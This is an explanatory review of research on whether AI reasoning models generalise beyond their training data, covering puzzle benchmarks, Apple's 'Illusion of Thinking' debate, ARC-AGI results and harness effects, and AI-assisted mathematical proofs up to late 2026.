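Contamination can distort comparisons between original and altered questions in two ways. If a model has memorised the original questions, its score on them is too high, which makes the gap between the two scores too large. Once researchers publish the altered questions, later models may train on those too, and the gap may close even though the models are no better at new problems.

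For this reason, when Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models, they left out the two puzzles most likely to have leaked. They used the friends puzzle and two harder ones, about a larger family and about circles of colleagues. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary language models, the largest of which averaged well below 20% on these three puzzles. But most reasoning models' accuracy still varied greatly from one version of a puzzle to another. The table gives some models' average accuracy on the friends puzzle and on MATH-500, a set of advanced school mathematics problems.

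| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Two closed models from OpenAI, o1-preview and o3-mini, did better, averaging above 70% with only small differences between versions of the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out contamination for these models because their training data are secret.

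All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published repeat on 2026 models. Since the puzzles are now public, a repeat would need new ones with the same structure. The researchers also admit that four to six versions per puzzle is a small number. The results show that a model's accuracy can depend on the particular numbers in a puzzle, but they don't show how common this is across simple problems.

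### Relations and analogies

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 were trained largely on mathematics and programming, so researchers also tested them on other subjects. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) uses problems about positions in space and time, in which a model has to combine several stated relations to infer a new one.

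Suppose A is north-west of B, and B is north-east of C. Then A is further north than C, but it could be north-west, north or north-east of it. Suppose also that A is north-east of D, and D is south-east of C. This second chain shows only that A is further east than C. Together, the two chains show that A is north-east of C. Someone who follows only one chain can't find the answer, and someone who settles on one possibility too early may get it wrong.

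Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary language models on problems with a single chain, but struggled when they had to combine several. Fine-tuned language models did somewhat better but still failed to generalise to problems with several chains. Problems with more chains also have more steps, so the models faced longer problems as well as an unfamiliar subject. These results are therefore less direct evidence that models depend on familiar wording than the family puzzle is.

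In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of a set of analogy problems. In one kind of problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the question is how "i j k l" should change. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell objected that such problems might resemble text in the training data, so they tested people and GPT models on versions with altered alphabets. If the alphabet begins u, j, r, q, k, then "u j r q" should become "u j r k". People did about as well as before, while GPT models did much worse. The human scores make this comparison especially useful, because Wu and colleagues only hypothesised that people given enough time would cope with their altered tasks.

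Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require a model to count along an unfamiliar sequence, which language models were known to be bad at. They reported that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of making the analogy. Lewis and Mitchell rightly note that people manage it without a computer. But if a model identifies the right change and then miscounts, it has understood the analogy and failed at counting. Długosz and colleagues found much the same with school problems, where the effect of large numbers disappeared once the models wrote code to do the arithmetic.

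### Lapses that people also show

People make mistakes on altered problems too. In Lake and Baroni's experiment with invented words, they got about a fifth of the answers wrong. A fair comparison with models therefore has to separate occasional lapses from the lack of a working method, and repeated attempts can help do this. Someone who is right 70% of the time and makes independent mistakes would be right about 90% of the time by taking the majority answer from nine attempts. On the family puzzles that models usually failed in Nezhurina and colleagues' study, the most common answer was wrong, so taking a majority would not help.

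A hurried person might also forget to count Alice, perhaps every time, but should be about as likely to do so with four brothers and two sisters as with three brothers and five sisters. The models' dependence on the numbers seems less like human error, though only testing people on the same versions could confirm this.

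## Do reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles?

Models made mistakes on the family puzzles when only the numbers changed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) instead kept a puzzle's rules fixed and made the puzzle bigger. They reported that the accuracy of reasoning models drops to nearly zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. The paper started a long argument, partly because some of its puzzles had no solution. The figures below come from the version revised in November 2025.

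### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted mathematics tests because of contamination. People scored higher on the 2025 questions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 ones, but models scored lower, perhaps because they had trained on the older questions. Puzzles reduce this problem because researchers can set them at any size, and a program can check every move. All four puzzles are variants of well-known ones, though, so contamination is still possible.

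In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n discs has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and no disc may lie on a smaller one. The usual method moves the top n − 1 discs out of the way, then the largest disc, then the n − 1 discs back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2ⁿ − 1.

In Checker Jumping, n red checkers and n blue ones stand in a line with one empty space between the colours, and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. The 2n checkers each travel n + 1 places, or 2n(n + 1) in total. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps of two places each. That leaves 2n places to cover by sliding, so the solution takes n² + 2n = (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

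In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat has two seats for up to three pairs and three seats for more. The length of the solution depends on both n and the number of seats, so it has no single formula, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) notes. In Blocks World, a model has to rearrange n stacked blocks by moving only the top block of a stack, and the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to n.

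Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1. Some tests added OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

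### Three levels of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, even when the ordinary and reasoning model in each pair had the same total number of tokens over many attempts.

The chains of thought followed the same division. On small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early and then carried on reasoning. In one two-disc example, it found the three-move solution and went through it six more times. On medium-sized puzzles, the right solution tended to come late, after several wrong ones. From eight discs upwards, almost none of the solutions it tried were right.

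Reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, up to about the size at which they began to fail, and then wrote less. The drop was largest for o3-mini, and it happened when most attempts were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on how reasoning models scale. A simpler possibility is that models stop early when the full answer would be very long.

In what may be the paper's most striking test, the prompt contained pseudocode for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it, in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the supplied pseudocode tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so following it means doing the whole search. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, but a model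 has to keep track of many nested calls. An easier method is to move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and, on the turns in between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A model given this rule might have solved larger puzzles.

### A reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. "C. Opus" is the language model Claude Opus, listed with Anthropic as its affiliation, so people easily mistook the reply for Anthropic's official answer to Apple. The human author, Alex Lawsen, gave his affiliation as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Later papers, such as the replication described below, cite the reply under his name alone.

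Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces a later post in which Lawsen says he meant his response to the Apple paper as obvious satire. The Decoder reports that he called it a joke full of errors, and Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* calls it an "error-ridden joke". But Kellogg also points out that it identified real faults in the Apple paper, so its objections need checking one at a time.

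### Were the answers too long to write?

Opus and Lawsen's main objection was that the models ran out of output tokens. The models had to write each Tower of Hanoi move in the form [1, 0, 2]. Suppose that each move takes about 10 tokens, including commas, spaces and brackets.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
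| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

No model could have written out the 15-disc solution, even at half as many tokens per move, so it was a mistake to score the failure to do so as a reasoning failure. The revision removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs. Even 12 may be too many. The prompt told models to write the complete list of moves for every solution they considered, so a model would need room for at least two lists.

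The token limit doesn't explain why models failed at eight discs. Opus and Lawsen claimed that it did, using the formula 5(2ⁿ − 1)² for the number of tokens, which assumes that a model rewrites the whole list of moves after every move. The formula gives about 325,000 tokens for eight discs, but DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles with a limit of 64,000, so the formula can't be right. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that models never reached a 30,000-token limit on the Tower of Hanoi.

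Opus and Lawsen had a better point about models that stop on purpose. They quote one that began listing the moves and then wrote that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". It would be unfair to mark this as a collapse of reasoning. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues answered that most failures were not of this kind, since the first illegal move usually came early. With ten discs, it came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves.

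### River crossings with no solution

The original paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which are impossible because three seats are enough for at most five pairs. With four seats, any number can cross. Models therefore scored zero on the impossible puzzles, and the revision kept only those with fewer than six pairs. The reason given in the revision is that larger puzzles need a four-seat boat, which changes their structure. The revision does not plainly state that the removed puzzles had no solution.

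Shojaee and colleagues replied that their conclusion still held because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable puzzles only. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-seat boat, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The early collapse on River Crossing was therefore a weakness of the models Apple tested, and not necessarily of reasoning models in general.

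The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, which takes 99 crossings over and 98 back. Everyone is always with their own agent, so the constraint is never broken. This method needs four seats. Gemini did much worse on the puzzles with four or five pairs and three seats, though they are far smaller. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that these puzzles have very few valid solutions. That is plausible, but they support it by saying that larger three-seat puzzles are easier, and by their own criterion those have no solution.

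Size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, as Opus and Lawsen had also argued. Anyone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between moves, but River Crossing requires a search. Shojaee and colleagues found that models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four in River Crossing. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so models had less chance to learn their solutions. If so, the failure is evidence for the brittle view, though nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check the training data.

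### Slips or a missing method

After these corrections, the failure on the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs remained. To test whether long answers caused it, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. Over ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four discs. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

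A steady rate of small errors could produce this pattern. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate on eight discs, which take 255 moves, would mean it got each move right 99.3% of the time. The same accuracy would give 43% success at seven discs, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten, which looks like a sudden collapse. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't prevent these failures, because one wrong move still spoils the attempt.

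Shojaee and colleagues rejected a related explanation, that the failures come from randomness in how models pick each token. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it did slightly worse, failing at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but the most probable token can be wrong, so errors could still have accumulated.

The position of the first mistake is better evidence against a steady error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If every move were equally reliable, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles. The model seems to have carried out the procedure less reliably when the puzzle was larger, which a learner with a fully general method should not do.

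### What changes when a model can run code

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the solution itself. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though they say they ran too few trials for a reliable accuracy figure. This task is much easier, because the program is only a few lines long however many discs there are.

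Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't show understanding. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and is testing what the student understands. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. Whether a test should allow tools depends on whether it is meant to measure what the whole system can do or what the network itself has learned.

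*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses randomly generated puzzles to avoid the problem of familiar programs. A hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a label. Each clause of the rule is "on" in a row if its switch and three particular data bits are all 1. The label is 1 if an odd number of clauses are on. The model receives the clauses found so far and 32 labelled rows, and must name the three data bits in the next clause. With 12 data bits, there are 220 possible answers.

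Suppose two of the known clauses are on in some row and the label is 1. Two clauses alone would give 0, so the new clause must also be on, and its three bits must all be 1 in that row. A handful of such rows usually leaves only one possible answer. More known clauses mean more checking, but the method is the same. The table shows how many answers two 2026 models got right.

| Known clauses | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
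|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues supplied the correct clauses at every stage, so a mistake at one stage could not carry over to the next. But a single stage can still require many checks. About half of the known clauses have their switch set in any row, so with 255 clauses, a model that used all 32 rows would have to make about 4,080 checks. If each check were 99.9% accurate, the model would get them all right 1.7% of the time.

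Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the program helps models that cannot run it. Two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models first solved a stage with code. The researchers then left the working program in the conversation, turned off code execution and gave the models the next stage. Both models did about as well as guessing, even with three chances to revise. As in Apple's similar test with the supplied algorithm, having the right procedure in the prompt did not enable the models to carry it out.

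The paper calls its task out-of-distribution reasoning because the random rules almost certainly do not occur in any training data. But the models often succeed on equally new rules with 15 clauses, so their failures come from the amount of computation required. The results therefore concern length generalisation. The study did not include Apple's puzzles, so it doesn't show how many discs these 2026 models could manage in the Tower of Hanoi.

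### Robots and a built-in planner

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs. After the Apple paper came out, he wrote that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he says that a robot study from Tufts University vindicates the Apple paper.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of system on a simulated Tower of Hanoi, in which a robot had to pick up and move the blocks. The first, vision-language-action models, are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into a robot's movements. The second, a neuro-symbolic system, combines neural networks with a symbolic planner that applies the rules of the puzzle. With three blocks, the neuro-symbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the best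 vision-language-action model 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had trained on, the neuro-symbolic system succeeded 78% of the time and the vision-language-action models never did.

The three-block puzzle takes seven moves, and a robot can fail by dropping a block as well as by choosing the wrong one. A 34% success rate over seven moves corresponds to 86% per move, which would give about 10% over the 15 moves of the four-block puzzle. The fall to zero is not far from what accumulating errors would produce. The study gives good evidence that a planner helps a robot with long tasks, but little about whether large language models have learned the method.

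The planner also generalises to four blocks because its designers gave it symbolic rules that hold for any number of blocks. Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built and that a general one would have to work out what it needs for each task. Language models that write and run their own code come closer to a general system, since the network produces the symbolic program. Their success fits Marcus's case for hybrid systems, but it shows that the network can supply the symbolic part without a designer's help.

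### What a failed execution shows

A person who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 written moves, but that would not show that they had learned only the small cases. Marcus replies that people who master the puzzle develop more robust solutions than language models do. He may be right, but the Apple paper contains no results for people, and a comparison would have to test them under the same conditions as the models, with no physical discs to look at.

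A failure on a long puzzle shows that a model can't be relied on for long problems without tools, and it counts against any claim that reasoning models generalise to any length. It doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the general rule. Two kinds of evidence would separate occasional slips from a missing rule: the accuracy of single moves and the type of mistake. Accuracy could be tested from randomly chosen correct positions in puzzles of different sizes. If it stayed the same from 5 discs to 12, the model would have a general method that it carries out imperfectly. As for the type of mistake, losing track of a disc after 100 moves looks like a slip, but making an illegal move early in a short puzzle does not.

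A model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi has represented a method that works for every size, but it may have copied the program from one of many examples in its training data. Solving Koplow and colleagues' random rules is better evidence of generalisation, because the model has to apply what it knows about logic and programming to a rule that nobody has written down before.

The River Crossing failures are the hardest to explain as slips. Shojaee and colleagues reproduce an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the puzzle with two pairs. The model rejected several legal moves as violations of the rule about agents, then missed a real violation on its third crossing and declared the solution correct. The prompt had included a correct five-crossing solution for two pairs as an example of the format.

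## What do successes on new problems show about generalisation?

The Apple study used variants of well-known puzzles, so it is hard to tell what its results show about new problems. Better evidence comes from problems whose solutions could not have been in the training data. Researchers can invent such problems and keep them secret, or use questions that nobody has answered yet.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

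In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a test in which every task has its own rule, so knowing the answers to other tasks should not help. Each task shows two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples such as completing a pattern and moving objects as if gravity pulled them.

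The table shows a tiny task with a gravity rule. Each group of three digits is one row of a 3 × 3 grid, listed from top to bottom. A 0 is an empty cell, and the other digits are colours.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 200, 003, 000 | 000, 000, 203 |
| Second example | 040, 010, 000 | 000, 040, 010 |
| Test | 502, 000, 600 | ? |

The first example also fits the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row", but the second example rules this out, because the 4 stops on top of the 1. The test answer is 000, 500, 602. The examples still don't fully determine the rule, since colour 5 might behave differently from the others. People agree on the answer because they make similar assumptions about objects, and ARC-AGI tests whether a model makes them too.

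Giving every task a new rule does not guarantee that the tasks are hard to solve by other means. In the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, estimates that brute-force search could have reached 49% as early as 2020. Such a search tries combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduces the examples.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has rules that combine more parts. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on it. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, announced on 4 December 2026 that the new winner had scored 91.25%. Competition entries must run offline and their code is public, so other researchers can study how the winning system works.

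### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with 135 small games. Players get no explanation of the rules, the controls or the goal. In the game cd82, for example, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce the picture in the top left corner.

The score for each level depends on how few actions the model needs:

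score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.

Here h is the number of actions a person needed and a is the number the model needed. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 14 scores 51% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, h comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary player would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates the average tester's score at 48%. ARC Prize's statement that people solve 100% of the games refers to finishing them, so it is not comparable with a model's score.

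The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize has not published. ARC Prize tests every company's models with the same standard harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs and memory during a test. It also runs some models with their provider's own system for managing long conversations.

| Date of report | Model | Standard harness | Provider's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
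| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the spring models did so badly. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare the models' written reasoning with it. People then checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

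The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus had learned by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. It then wasted its actions testing rules that ls20 didn't have. The brittle view predicts this kind of error, because a superficial resemblance to the training data determined what the model did.

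In other runs, a model won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them, which the second level required, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

### What the two harnesses measure

Part of the failure came from how the standard harness handled memory. In July, OpenAI found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest moves. The model could still see its recent moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output,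 when the harness kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves.

Lost memory could explain some of the behaviour in the 160 runs. GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect in the game ar25 but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, as a player who forgot their reasoning after each move might. Lost memory is less likely to explain the first guess of Breakout. It also leaves a good part of GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness unexplained, since the model still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester with both settings on.

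GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did much better on both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores with different amounts of reasoning before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher on the provider's system without reasoning than on the standard harness at maximum effort. If the lowest reasoning setting really leaves no private reasoning to preserve, the gain at that setting must come from something else, most likely the better record of earlier moves.

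The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies and tests whether a model can decide what to write down for later. The provider's system tests how well a model learns a game when it can remember playing it. This second test is more relevant to generalisation, because the human testers also remembered what they had done. The low scores from the spring are therefore weaker evidence of brittleness than they first seemed.

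A harness could also raise scores by supplying knowledge about the games, which would be a good reason to discount the result. ARC Prize and Duke University tested this with a harness that people had written for one game. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The provider's system contains nothing about any game, so it can't have raised scores this way. Chollet accepts general settings of this kind "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

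With the provider's system, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position and state. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write code, and it wrote small programs for each game, including one that predicted how guards would move. Each run therefore produced something like the explicit rules that the spring models had failed to find.

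### How much came from practice on similar tasks?

The scores above come from unpublished games, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. But a developer could generate thousands of small games like the 25 public ones and train a model to explore them. Outsiders can't check whether any company did this.

Some evidence suggests that practice of this sort mattered for the earlier versions. ARC's grids are given to models as digits, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports ARC Prize's finding that some models used the correct colour for each digit without being told the mapping. They had probably trained on ARC data. Cognizant's researchers trained a 75-million-parameter model from scratch on ARC tasks alone, in about four hours. It solved about 76% of the public test tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own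 figures, but they suggest that a small model can do well on the first version by practising on similar tasks, without much of that ability carrying over to the second.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to interpret. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model solved five games that no model had solved before. It also turned games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. This doesn't show how the model learned to play that way. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones. Training on the public games could explain the gap, but the unpublished ones may be harder.

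Lake and Baroni's network could learn new artificial languages only if they came from the family it had practised on. Similarly, if a model had trained on many generated games, each unpublished game might be a new member of a familiar family. The model would still have to discover the rules by playing, which is more than recalling an answer, but only tests on a different sort of problem would show how far that ability reached. ARC Prize warns that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

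### From secret answers to unknown ones

Research mathematics is a very different sort of problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple paper with an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in May 2026. The two results may be hard to reconcile partly because the Apple paper tested models from early 2025, which had to write out very long answers by hand.

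FrontierMath, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch published its hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the test in June 2026 and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, of which 98% is 42. The corrections can't explain so large a rise, but the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so the score is evidence of generalisation only if those answers stayed out of the training data.

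An open problem avoids this difficulty, unless a forgotten paper has already solved it. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Gary Marcus responded the next day in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), objecting that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training, and had given no failure rate. It was also unclear whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it after Lean had found mistakes. He allowed that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, but said it might also be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain", with no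 use outside mathematics.

The failure rate matters because a checker can make an unreliable model look reliable. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one proof, which Lean will pick out. In a field without a checker, a user of the same model would get a wrong answer 999 times in 1,000 and might not know it. So 722 manuscripts would be stronger evidence of reliability if OpenAI's model had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried 100,000.

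A proof checker can only select from the proofs a model produces. If a proof needs 50 decisions with ten plausible options each, random guessing would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, far more than any company could make. A success rate of one in 1,000 on a new theorem would therefore still require the model to be far better than chance at picking promising steps in an unfamiliar situation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

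A larger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The hypothesis concerns a function closely related to how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the points where this function is zero, apart from a known set, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

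Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement in the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. An author could also include an unproven assumption. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of known mathematics, checked both points and certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independently written checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

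Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without errors and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the proof also covers a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broadest versions.

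The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not imply doubt about the proof.

By late November, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*. A shorter proof is easier for people to study, and studying it is the best way to find out which of its ideas were new.

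### New combinations in a checkable domain

The account of how Alpöge and Claude found the proof supports the view that such work requires combining known ideas in new ways. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how many the proof needed. The breakthrough came on 15 November, about six weeks after serious work began, when they combined several existing methods. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Claude proposed important ideas at this stage.

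If this account is right, the training data contained the parts of the proof but not their combination, so the proof is an example of compositional generalisation on a far larger scale than SCAN. Adapting Stepanov's method might even count as what OMEGA calls transformative generalisation, which requires a new strategy, although Alpöge seems to have contributed that step. Because Lean checked every step of the proof, Claude can't have reached a right answer by wrong reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues' models sometimes did.

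Claude's share of the credit should be treated with caution. Alpöge chose the direction of the research, so the result is the joint work of a mathematician and a model. He also wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The account of how the ideas came together depends on this description, though Lean's check of the proof does not.

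Marcus wrote before this proof appeared, but his questions about training and failure rates apply to it as well. One verified proof of a problem this hard makes it hard to argue that the model only repeats what it has memorised. The proof doesn't resolve his doubt about generality, because mathematics is unusual in having a checker that can reject any mistake. A company can use that checker to train a model on its own attempts and to discard bad answers afterwards.

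Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC Prize think the proofs and the games depend on the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore. This is plausible, and if general-purpose models do well at both, that counts against the idea that their skill is confined to mathematics. But the games also have fixed rules and show when a level is complete, so they extend the evidence only to a second domain with clear feedback.

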